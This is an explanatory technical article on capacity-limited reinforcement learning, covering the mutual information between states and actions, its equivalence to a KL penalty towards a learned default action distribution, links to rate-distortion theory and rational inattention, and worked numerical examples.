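# Capacity-Limited Reinforcement Learning: Penalising the Mutual Information Between States and Actions

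## Measuring how far an agent's actions depend on its state

Capacity-limited reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward while limiting how much its actions depend on its situation. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An ordinary agent will respond to any detail of its situation if doing so earns even slightly more reward. A capacity limit caps this dependence, which is measured in bits using a quantity from information theory called mutual information. Cognitive scientists use the limit to model people and animals, whose attention and memory are finite. Some machine-learning researchers hope that it also makes artificial agents more robust, since simpler behaviour may work better when the environment changes.

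### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning problems usually take the form of a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) uses a typical small example, a grid of 8 by 8 cells. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The reward is −1 for each step, −10 for falling into a hole and 10 for reaching the goal.

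The agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives rewards of −1, −1 and then 10 has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, compared with 8 without discounting. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. This aim ignores the resources an agent needs to carry out the policy, an omission that Tishby and Polani set out to address in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* (2011).

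### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely options has 2 bits. A flip of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits, because the result is easy to predict.

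KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected log-ratio by which one distribution departs from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

If p is a 90/10 coin and q a fair one, D(p‖q) is 0.53 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.74 bits, so unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and infinite if an outcome possible under p has zero probability under q. It can be read as the extra bits per symbol that a code built for q uses when the data follow p.

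Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears once the other is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives an example that shows why he did not simply count errors to measure how much information gets through a noisy channel. A source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips 1 in 100 of them. The channel transmits 919 bits a second, fewer than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty subtracts 0.081 bits per digit. If the noise is so strong that each received digit is a coin flip, no information gets through,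 even though half the digits are still right by chance.

### A policy as a noisy channel

The same arithmetic applies to an agent. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024), Lai and Gershman describe a policy as a communication channel: the state is the input, the action is the output, and any randomness in the agent's choices plays the part of the noise. The information that gets through is the policy information,

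I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/P(a)]

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. P(s) is how often the agent is in state s. P(a) = Σ P(s)π(a|s) is the marginal action distribution, meaning how often the policy takes each action, averaged over the states it meets. Cognitive scientists mostly call I(S;A) "policy complexity".

Suppose there are four equally likely states and four actions, and that each state has its own right action, which earns 1 while the others earn 0. These five policies show what the measure does and does not count:

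| Policy | H(A) | H(A\|S) | I(S;A), bits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same action in every state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A random action in every state | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One action for states 1 and 2, another for states 3 and 4, each right in one state of its pair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The right action 81% of the time, otherwise one of the rest at random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
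| The right action always | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |

The rigid and random policies both have 0 bits of policy information. This measure is low when an observer can infer little about the state from the action, whether the agent always acts the same way or varies its actions at random. A low value is therefore not evidence that behaviour is predictable. The two middle policies each have 1 bit but earn very different rewards.

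The mutual information between states and actions is at most log₂N bits for a policy that chooses among N actions, as Liu and Gershman (2025) note in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*. In the 8-by-8 grid, identifying the agent's cell among 64 equally likely ones takes 6 bits, but with four moves, each action can carry at most 2 bits about the cell.

P(s) matters just as much. If the agent spends 97% of its time in state 1 and 1% in each of the others, the last policy in the table, which is always right, carries only 0.24 bits, because the action is nearly always the same. A figure for policy information therefore means little without a stated distribution of states.

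The mutual information I(S;A) can be interpreted as a communication rate, in bits per decision. In *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), a decision-maker sees the situations of many agents and sends a message to a controller, which decodes from it the action each agent should take. As the number of agents grows, the shortest message that conveys the policy perfectly approaches I(S;A) bits per agent. With fewer agents, I(S;A) is a lower bound. This rate does not measure how long a written description of the policy would be.

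### The constrained problem

Capacity-limited reinforcement learning asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose policy information stays under a capacity limit C:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to I(S;A) ≤ C

In the four-state task, the best average reward the agent can achieve is 0.25 when C = 0, 0.81 when C = 1 bit, and the maximum of 1.00 when C = 2 bits. The first bit therefore adds 0.56 and the second only 0.19. Raising C beyond 2 bits changes nothing, because more information would not improve the agent's choices. Liu and Gershman call the curve of best achievable reward against policy information the reward-complexity frontier.

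Many papers replace the hard limit with a penalty, subtracting λ·I(S;A) from the return, where the weight λ is the reward given up per nat. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* that each limit has a penalty weight that induces it. The penalty also equals a KL penalty for departing from a default action distribution that ignores the state.

The constrained problem is a close relative of an older one. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon introduced in 1959, deals with lossy compression. The stock example, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) also uses, is an image that has to shrink to fewer bits without looking too much worse. The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the fewest bits that keep the expected loss of fidelity, the distortion, at or below D:

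R(D) = min I(X;Z) subject to E[d(X,Z)] ≤ D

X is the original, Z the compressed version, and d(x,z) the loss from having z in place of x. Turned around, the distortion-rate function gives the least distortion that a budget of R bits allows. To get from images to agents, read the state as the original, the action as the compressed version, and forgone reward as the distortion. In the four-state task the distortion is the chance of a wrong action, and the textbook formula for this case is

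R(D) = 2 − h(D) − D log₂3

where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. Setting R to 1 bit gives D ≈ 0.19, which is where the 81% in the table comes from.

The correspondence is exact for one-off decisions like this. It becomes less exact when decisions follow one another, as Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's actions change which states it meets, so the source changes with the policy, whereas an image stays the same however it is compressed. The loss from a wrong action also changes, because it depends on how the agent will behave afterwards. To handle the changing source, some researchers fix the distribution of states in advance, while others use the distribution that the policy produces. Two papers that both limit I(S;A) may therefore be limiting different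 quantities.

### What "capacity" means here

Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the most information it could carry under any distribution of inputs, so capacity depends only on the channel. The information actually carried also depends on how often each input occurs. The always-right policy has a Shannon capacity of 2 bits per decision, but it carries only 0.24 bits when the agent spends 97% of its time in one state. This literature's "capacity limit" applies to the information actually carried, so a limit of half a bit would allow the policy in that case.

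Tishby and Polani compare two optimisation problems. In the rate-distortion problem, the input distribution is fixed and the task is to find the channel that carries the least information while meeting some other requirement. The capacity problem is to find the inputs that carry the most information through a fixed channel. An agent choosing a policy is choosing a channel, so its problem is a rate-distortion problem, and "rate-limited" would have been the more exact name. The usual defence of "capacity" is that C stands for some physical bottleneck in the agent, such as working memory, through which the state must pass on its way to the action. That is reasonable, but writers easily start using "capacity" for the information itself. For example, a figure caption in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (2024) describes a policy as having "a capacity of 3 bits", where the 3 bits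 are the information the policy carries.

Some related work uses "capacity" in Shannon's sense. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) treats an agent's actions as the input to a channel and the resulting states as its output, and studies how large a message the agent could send this way while still earning a required reward. Capacity here is a maximum, and more of it is better. "Policy information capacity" is a different quantity, the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its return. Researchers have used it to score how hard a task is, but Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) found it misleading in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*.

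### Where the idea came from

Shannon's 1959 paper noted a connection with control theory in passing, according to *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020). The idea that decision-makers have a limited capacity to process information first took hold in economics. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher A. Sims required that actions depend on observations only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity. He wanted to explain why people and firms react slowly to news, and proposed that they cannot attend to all of it.

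In the theory that grew from this, the decision-maker chooses what to notice. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the example of a manager who sets a price without full knowledge of the market. She in effect picks how closely her price will track each market condition, and she tracks most closely where mistakes are expensive. Sims imposed a hard limit on the mutual information between conditions and actions, while the basic model in the 2021 review applies a penalty of λ per unit. Reinforcement learning later used both versions.

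The manager in that example makes a single decision. Tishby and Polani studied sequences of decisions, where each action leads to a new state and a new choice. They defined "information-to-go" as the information still to be processed from the present onwards, and showed that it obeys a step-by-step recursion like the one that reinforcement learning uses for future reward. This quantity is broader than I(S;A) because it includes both the information the agent needs to select its actions and the information the environment processes in moving to its next state. An agent would therefore be penalised for surprising changes in its environment as well as for distinguishing between states. In 2012 Tishby and two co-authors concentrated on the agent's part of this information, which they called control information, and traded it off against reward.

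The name "capacity-limited reinforcement learning" comes from the group of Chris R. Sims, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (not the economist). Malloy and colleagues, working with Sims and researchers at IBM, argued that any physical system, biological or artificial, transmits information at a finite rate, so an agent should make the best use of a limited channel from state to action. Such a limit also discourages a policy from taking very different actions in similar states for a tiny gain in reward, which they hoped would help it generalise to conditions it had not trained on. A month later, the group applied the limit to games with several learning agents in *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* (2020).

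Wu and Sims present their contribution as a new use of an objective that was already established by 2026. They treat the amount of information an agent uses in a given state as a prediction of how long it will hesitate there before acting.

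## Why the limit equals a KL penalty towards a default action distribution

The policy information is awkward to penalise directly because it contains the marginal action distribution P(a), which makes the penalty for an action in one state depend on what the agent does in all the others. Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing a default action distribution ρ(a), which doesn't depend on the state, and subtracting reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from it. When ρ(a) minimises the average KL divergence across states, that average equals the policy information.

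### The decomposition

For any policy, any default and any distribution of states, the average KL divergence from the default is

Σ P(s) D(π(·|s)‖ρ) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)]

Multiplying and dividing by P(a) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)] = log [π(a|s)/P(a)] + log [P(a)/ρ(a)]

The average of the first term is I(S;A), by definition. The second term does not contain the state, so its average depends only on how often the agent takes each action overall. It comes to Σ P(a) log [P(a)/ρ(a)], which is the KL divergence of the marginal action distribution from the default. Hence

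Σ P(s) D(π(·|s)‖ρ) = I(S;A) + D(P(a)‖ρ)

Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, the average penalty is never less than the policy information, and it comes down to that value at exactly one default, the marginal:

min over ρ of Σ P(s) D(π(·|s)‖ρ) = I(S;A)

This is a textbook result. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the decomposition the "golden formula" and describe the marginal as a centre of gravity, the distribution closest on average to the agent's action distributions across states. Hashidate (2026) proves the result for economic choice in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*. The proof also covers defaults that give zero probability to an action the agent sometimes takes. Such defaults make the penalty infinite, so they cannot minimise it.

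### A check with numbers

Suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two states. It goes left 90% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2, and otherwise goes right. Overall it goes left 60% of the time. The table gives its KL divergence from three defaults, in bits:

| Default (left/right) | In state 1 | In state 2 | Average | I(S;A) | Marginal from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
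| 0.5/0.5 | 0.531 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.296 | 0.029 |
| 0.6/0.4 (the marginal) | 0.326 | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 0 | 1.490 | 0.745 | 0.296 | 0.449 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to the average. The marginal gives the lowest average penalty, although the 50/50 default gives a lower penalty in state 2 and the 90/10 default gives zero penalty in state 1.

The penalty for a single action can be negative. In state 1, going left has a penalty of log₂(0.9/0.6) = 0.58 bits, while going right has a penalty of −2 bits because the agent goes right less often there than it does overall. Wu and Sims subtract the penalty for the chosen action from the reward at each step. The average penalty within a state is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative.

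Signs are easy to get wrong here. Malloy and colleagues set out to show that their capacity limit is a special case of KL-penalised learning, but the derivation they print drops the minus sign from the definition of entropy. It ends with the average of −log [π(a|s)/P(a)], which for the policy above is −0.296 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, and an agent penalised by this quantity would gain reward by depending more on its state. With the minus sign kept in both entropies, the derivation gives

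I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/P(a)]

In the same paper, the value network's loss has the right signs, but the printed loss for the policy network has them reversed again. Anyone implementing the method from the equations will need to correct the policy loss.

### From a limit to a penalty weight

A hard limit C and a penalty weight λ impose the same kind of trade-off, but their values do not always correspond one to one.

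Going from λ to C requires no assumptions. For every positive λ, a policy that maximises return minus λ·I(S;A) also maximises return under some limit C. Suppose such a policy has I(S;A) = 1 bit. Any other policy with 1 bit or less has an equal or smaller penalty, so if its return were higher, its penalised return would be higher too, which contradicts the first policy being optimal. The first policy therefore has the highest return possible under the limit C = 1 bit.

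Finding the λ that matches a capacity limit C depends on the shape of the reward-complexity frontier. For a single decision with a fixed distribution of states, the frontier is concave, so each extra nat adds no more reward than the one before. This is because expected reward is linear in the policy, while policy information is convex in it, as proved in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. Mixing two policies equally in every state therefore gives the average of their rewards and at most the average of their information. A concave curve has a tangent at every point in its interior, and the matching λ is the slope of that tangent, which is the rate at which reward increases per extra nat.

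In the earlier task with four equally likely states, where D is the chance of a wrong action, this slope is

λ = 1 / ln [3(1 − D)/D]

A limit of 1 bit gives D ≈ 0.19, so the matching λ is about 0.39 per nat. λ falls to zero as C rises towards 2 bits, and grows without bound as C falls towards zero. In this example, each C between 0 and 2 bits has exactly one λ.

In other tasks, λ and C do not match one to one. Hashidate considers two states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, each with its own right action, which gives a reward of 1. Always choosing the first action, regardless of the state, gives an average reward of 0.7. The first small amount of information adds reward at a rate of 1.18 per nat, so for any λ above 1.18 the agent does best to ignore the state, and all those weights match C = 0. Where a frontier has a straight stretch, one λ matches a range of limits, because every policy along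 the stretch has the same score at that λ.

The two forms also differ when the limit is loose, as it is for any C above 2 bits in the four-state task. A loose limit corresponds to λ = 0. If several policies tie for the highest return, a loose limit allows any of them, while a tiny positive λ selects the one that carries the least information. Malloy and colleagues consider this preference for less information an advantage for generalisation.

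Their claim that every limit has a matching weight is less certain for sequences of decisions. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, likewise write the two problems as equivalent without proving it. The concavity argument does not apply here because the policy now affects which states the agent meets. For example, one policy might keep the agent in room A, where it always goes left, and another might keep it in room B, where it always goes right. The mutual information between states and actions is 0 bits under each policy. If the agent instead divides its time equally between the rooms, still going left in A and right in B, the mutual information is 1 bit, which is more than the average for the two policies.

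Without concavity, some limits may have no matching weight. Suppose the best returns at 0, 1 and 2 bits are 0, 4 and 10. The 1-bit policy beats the 0-bit policy only if λ is below 4 per bit, and beats the 2-bit policy only if λ is above 6. No λ selects it, although it is the best policy when C is 1 bit. A designer who needs a particular limit should therefore measure the trained agent's policy information rather than infer it from λ.

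### Choosing the policy and the default together

Substituting the minimum over defaults for I(S;A) turns the penalised problem into

maximise over π and ρ: E[r(s,a)] − λ Σ P(s) D(π(·|s)‖ρ)

The minus sign turns the minimum into a maximum, so the agent maximises over both the policy and the default, in either order. If the default and the distribution of states are fixed, each state becomes a separate problem, which the agent solves by shifting probability from the default towards actions with higher reward. If the policy is fixed, the best default is the marginal distribution of actions.

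In a task with several steps, the penalty applies at every step, and discounting makes later penalties count for less. *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) shows that the best default is the average of the policy over the states the agent visits, with earlier visits counting for more. In a task that never ends, the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total penalty is λ·I(S;A)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the penalty for a single step.

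In practice, agents estimate the default as they learn. Grau-Moya and colleagues' agent samples states without the discount weights, which makes the estimate slightly wrong. *MIFLOW* (2026), a recent learning method for more flexible action distributions, learns its default from recent behaviour without assuming that it is the exact marginal. If a default ignores the state but differs from the true marginal, then by the decomposition the average penalty exceeds the policy information by the KL divergence between the two distributions. This also happens when the default's form is too simple to match the marginal. Malloy and colleagues use a bell curve, so an agent that steers either hard left or hard right receives an extra penalty even if its choice is independent of its state.

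### The same objective from probabilistic inference

Leibfried and Grau-Moya, in both of their 2019 papers, reach this objective by a different route, treating reinforcement learning as a problem of statistical inference. It begins with an agent that draws every action from the default ρ(a) and ignores its state. Together with the environment, this agent generates trajectories τ, or sequences of states and actions, with probability

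p(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ ρ(aₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The next ingredient is an imaginary event, "success", whose probability given a trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward/λ). The inference problem is to work out what the trajectory probably was, given that it succeeded. Exact calculation is usually intractable, so the method approximates the answer with the trajectories that a policy π(a|s) would generate in the same environment:

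q(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

A standard inequality of variational inference, the evidence lower bound, then gives

log p(success) ≥ E[log p(success|τ)] − D(q‖p)

where the expectation is over trajectories from q. In D(q‖p) the starting-state and transition probabilities cancel, since both distributions share the environment, and only the ratios π(aₜ|sₜ)/ρ(aₜ) remain. After multiplying by λ and dropping a constant, the right-hand side is

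E[Σ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − λ log [π(aₜ|sₜ)/ρ(aₜ)])]

With a fixed uniform ρ, maximising this bound over the policy is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Statisticians who use variational methods often also adjust the prior to raise the bound further. Here the prior is ρ, which is why many papers call the default distribution the "action prior". By the decomposition, the best prior is the marginal action distribution, and with that prior the penalty equals the policy information.

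The inference derivation gives a reason to learn the default and lets researchers use variational inference methods. It is weaker as an argument for limiting information in the first place. The success event is artificial, and its exponential form is chosen to make the reward a simple sum. The discount factor is also added after the derivation.

### What other defaults penalise

Several well-known methods use the same kind of KL penalty with a different default. The table compares them on two policies from the four-state task, one that always takes the right action and one that takes the same action in every state. The figures are average penalties in bits, before multiplying by λ.

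| Default | Quantity penalised | Always right | Same action always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over N actions (maximum-entropy reinforcement learning) | log N − H(A\|S) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Another fixed ρ(a), here 70% on the repeated action and 10% on each of the rest | I(S;A) + D(P(a)‖ρ) | 2.62 | 0.51 |
| Learned, ignores the state (the marginal) | I(S;A) | 2.00 | 0 |
| Learned, depends on part of the state, X (here, whether the state is 1–2 or 3–4) | I(S;A\|X) | 1.00 | 0 |
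| Learned, depends on the whole state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed reference policy, here one that is right 81% of the time | Average D(π(·\|s)‖reference) | 0.30 | 3.06 |

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning penalises any lack of randomness, so an agent that always takes the same action is penalised as much as one that deterministically picks a different action in each state. A learned default removes the penalty for favouring some actions overall and keeps the penalty for depending on the state. The two methods therefore respond differently to a larger λ. Under the uniform default of maximum-entropy learning, a larger λ typically makes the agent more random. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) studies a learned default in control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It finds conditions on λ under which the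 best controller is deterministic, ignoring the state and applying predetermined inputs.

A uniform default is a particularly poor fit when many actions are useless. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, tested this on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in simulated 3D worlds, with 648 possible actions. An agent with a learned default that ignored the state clearly outperformed one with a uniform default. The learned default put about 70% of its probability on moving forward and 10% on moving backward, which helped the agent explore. Both penalties discourage dependence on the state, so the gain probably came from removing the uniform default's extra penalty for favouring some actions. The gain disappeared with a smaller, hand-picked set of actions.

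A fixed reference policy has a quite different effect. In the table, the agent that always takes the right action has the full 2 bits of policy information, but its penalty is only 0.30 because the reference policy already responds to the state in much the same way. The penalty is ten times as large for the agent that ignores its state. A small KL divergence from a reference policy is therefore no evidence of low policy information.

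In language-model training, the reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning, whose answers depend heavily on the prompt. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) instead uses an optimised distribution over answers as the reference for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a family of methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The penalty then applies to the information the answer carries about the prompt.

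### Defaults that depend on part of the state

A learned default can also depend on some feature X of the state, such as the position of a robot's joints, and ignore the rest. Applying the decomposition separately to each group of states that share a value of X, and then averaging over the groups, gives

average KL from ρ(a|x) = I(S;A|X) + average D(P(a|x)‖ρ(a|x))

The KL penalty is smallest when the default is the agent's average behaviour given X, and it then equals the conditional mutual information I(S;A|X). This measures how much someone who already knows X learns about the state from seeing the action. *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* (2023) proves the same result for image classifiers, with the true label as X and the predicted label as the action.

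The total mutual information is I(S;A) = I(X;A) + I(S;A|X), and only the second term is penalised. In the four-state task, if the default depends on X and X identifies which pair of states the agent is in, 1 of the always-right agent's 2 bits is not penalised. X could also be the time. If an agent alternates between two actions by the clock and its state includes the clock, I(S;A) is 1 bit per step, but the penalty is zero when the default can depend on the time too. Enami and Kashima's controllers have such a default, a separate one for each time step.

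Galashov and colleagues at DeepMind developed this idea under the name "information asymmetry". They used the limit on information to help agents learn faster by reusing behaviour. A simulated humanoid has to walk wherever it is going, so a default that depends on the body but not on the destination will learn to walk. The penalty then applies only to the changes that the destination makes to the humanoid's actions.

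Their agents learned the default alongside the policy by training it to predict the policy's actions from the restricted information. A default given only information about the body usually gave the largest speed-up over maximum-entropy training when the body was complex and the task rewarded only reaching a goal. It made little or no difference with simple bodies or frequent rewards. In one run with a four-legged walker, the KL divergence was low while the walker moved between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the walker had to stop and turn.

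If the default depends on the whole state, it can copy the policy, and the penalty vanishes, as Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*. Here X = S, so the conditional information is zero. The penalty may still have some effect during training, because the copy lags behind the policy. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up on three more tasks, found that every learned default helped, but those with partial information did better than those with full information.

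Tirumala and colleagues split the policy into two levels. The upper level receives information about the task and sends a signal to the lower level, which moves the body without receiving that information itself. If the policy and the default share the lower level, the penalty applies only to the signal. The default can then represent a mixture of different movements, which a single bell curve over actions fits badly. In a box-moving task, the KL divergence between policy and default was 11.35 with the older single-level design and 2.64 with two levels. Part of that gap may come from differences between the two policies, but the decomposition does predict a smaller divergence when the default is closer to the agent's average behaviour.

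## The best policy under the limit in a single decision

For one decision with a fixed distribution of states, the penalised problem has an exact solution. For example, state 1 might occur with probability 0.9 and have A as its correct action, while state 2 occurs with probability 0.1 and has B. The agent earns 1 for the correct action and 0 otherwise. Always picking A earns 0.9 on average, so using information about the state can add at most 0.1.

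### The best policy for a given default

With the default ρ(a) held fixed, each state is a separate problem, in which the agent maximises

Σ π(a|s) r(s,a) − λ Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)]

The best policy multiplies the default probability of each action by an exponential of its reward:

π*(a|s) = ρ(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ ρ(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ)

Z(s) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(s,a) = λ log [π*(a|s)/ρ(a)] + λ log Z(s). Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

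λ log Z(s) − λ D(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s))

The agent's policy now appears only in the KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimum, and its score in state s is λ log Z(s).

Under this formula, the odds of one action over another are their default odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/λ). At λ = 1/3, an advantage of 1 in reward multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. Rewards and λ enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving λ.

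### Finding the default

The best default for a given policy is its marginal action distribution, as the previous section showed. The solution is therefore a policy and a default that are each the best choice given the other.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, simplify the search by substituting the best policy back into the objective. What remains is a problem in the default alone:

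maximise over ρ: λ Σ P(s) log Σ ρ(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ)

There is now one unknown per action, where before there was one for every pair of state and action. In the two-state example the only unknown is the default probability of A, and setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ(A) = (9e^(1/λ) − 1) / (10(e^(1/λ) − 1))

At λ = 1/3 the default probability of A is 0.942, so the default odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of A. In state 1 the reward multiplies those odds by 20, and the agent picks A 99.7% of the time. In state 2 the reward divides them by 20, and the agent picks B only 55.3% of the time. Averaging the probability of A over the two states gives 0.942 again, as it should.

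The formula reaches 1 when e^(1/λ) = 9, or λ = 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455. For any larger λ it gives a probability above 1, and the agent does best by always picking A. This policy carries 0 bits and earns 0.9. If the rarer state has probability p, the threshold is λ = 1/ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without bound as p approaches one half, so with two equally likely states no finite λ makes it best to ignore the state completely.

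Larger problems rarely have a formula for the default. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, after the information theorists Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who published it independently in 1972. It alternates two steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the current default.
2. Replace the default with the marginal action distribution of that policy.

Neither step can lower the score. Starting from a 50/50 default at λ = 1/3, the default probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.862, 0.917, 0.931 and 0.937, and reaches 0.942 by the eighth round. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the procedure converges to an optimal policy, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the number of rounds. The proof requires a starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state. It also takes the value of each action as given, which is harder to justify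 in a sequence of decisions.

Each round multiplies the default probability of action a by

m(a) = Σ P(s) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

Matějka and McKay derive the condition that, at the optimum, m(a) is exactly 1 for every action the agent uses. For every action it does not use, m(a) is at most 1. These conditions give a quick test of a proposed solution. For "always A" at λ = 0.5, m(B) is 0.9e⁻² + 0.1e² = 0.86, which is below 1, so B should have probability zero. The algorithm reaches that value only gradually, because it cuts B's probability by about 14% a round, and it slows further as λ nears the threshold. In *Geometric Methods for Finite Rational Inattention*, Armenter, Müller‐Itten and Stangebye (2024) recast the problem geometrically in fewer dimensions and report a solver that is faster and more accurate than earlier techniques.

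### The curve of reward against information

Solving the problem for a range of λ traces out the reward-complexity frontier. For the two-state example:

| λ | Default probability of A | Right in state 1 | Right in state 2 | Reward | I(S;A), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.455 or more | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.972 | 99.8% | 26.3% | 0.924 | 0.082 |
| 1/3 | 0.942 | 99.7% | 55.3% | 0.953 | 0.194 |
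| 0.25 | 0.915 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 0.982 | 0.339 |
| 0.20 | 0.905 | 99.9% | 93.9% | 0.993 | 0.411 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.900 | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.469 |

The whole curve has a simple equation. If R is the reward and h is the entropy of a two-way choice in bits, then

I(S;A) = h(0.1) − h(1 − R), for R between 0.9 and 1

The slope of the frontier, which equals λ, is 1/ln[R/(1 − R)] per nat. It starts at 0.455, where the agent ignores the state, and falls to zero as the agent approaches perfect accuracy. The first 0.194 bits add 0.053 to the reward, and the remaining 0.275 bits add 0.047.

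The same curve gives the least information needed to reach a given reward, as in rate-distortion theory. *Decision, Inference, and Information* sets up action selection this way. An agent needs at least 0.194 bits to reach a reward of 0.953.

### Where the errors go

With a fixed uniform default, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent at λ = 1/3 is right 95.3% of the time in each state. It earns the same reward as the agent with the learned default, 0.953, but its actions carry 0.303 bits of information about the state, over 50% more.

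Over 1,000 decisions, both agents make about 47 mistakes. The agent with the learned default makes about 45 of them in the 100 decisions where the state is 2. The agent with the uniform default makes only 5 there, and 43 in the 900 decisions where the state is 1. The learned default saves information by concentrating errors in the rare state. The two agents have about the same overall score, even though the one with the learned default does little better than a coin flip in state 2.

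The exact tie in reward comes from the symmetry of this example. At λ = 0.5, the agent with the uniform default earns 0.881 using 0.185 bits, which is less than it would earn by always picking A, which requires no information. The uniform agent is also inefficient at λ = 1/3, since the best policy with 0.303 bits would earn 0.976.

Whether the agent neglects a rare state depends on how much reward it would lose there. If a match in state 2 earned a reward of 5 instead of 1, the agent would keep responding to that state until λ reached about 5.4, twelve times the old threshold. But the agent can judge mistakes only by the reward function. If a mistake in a rare state is disastrous but the reward function scores it as an ordinary mistake, the agent will neglect that state just as it does here.

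With more than two actions, the learned default can give some of them zero probability while the agent still responds to the state. Matějka and McKay illustrate this with a traveller choosing between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. Each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and the train is always worth 0.5. The less often both buses are fast together, the more likely at least one is fast, and the traveller concentrates on working out which. At λ = 0.4 and a correlation of −0.4 between the buses, the traveller never takes the train, even though it would be the best choice the 15% of the time when both buses are slow.

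An action with a default probability of zero also has zero probability in every state, because the optimal policy weights each action by its default probability. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) call the remaining actions the consideration set and give necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying it. In simple settings, this set contains the actions that are best when assessed individually, but in general the actions have to be assessed together.

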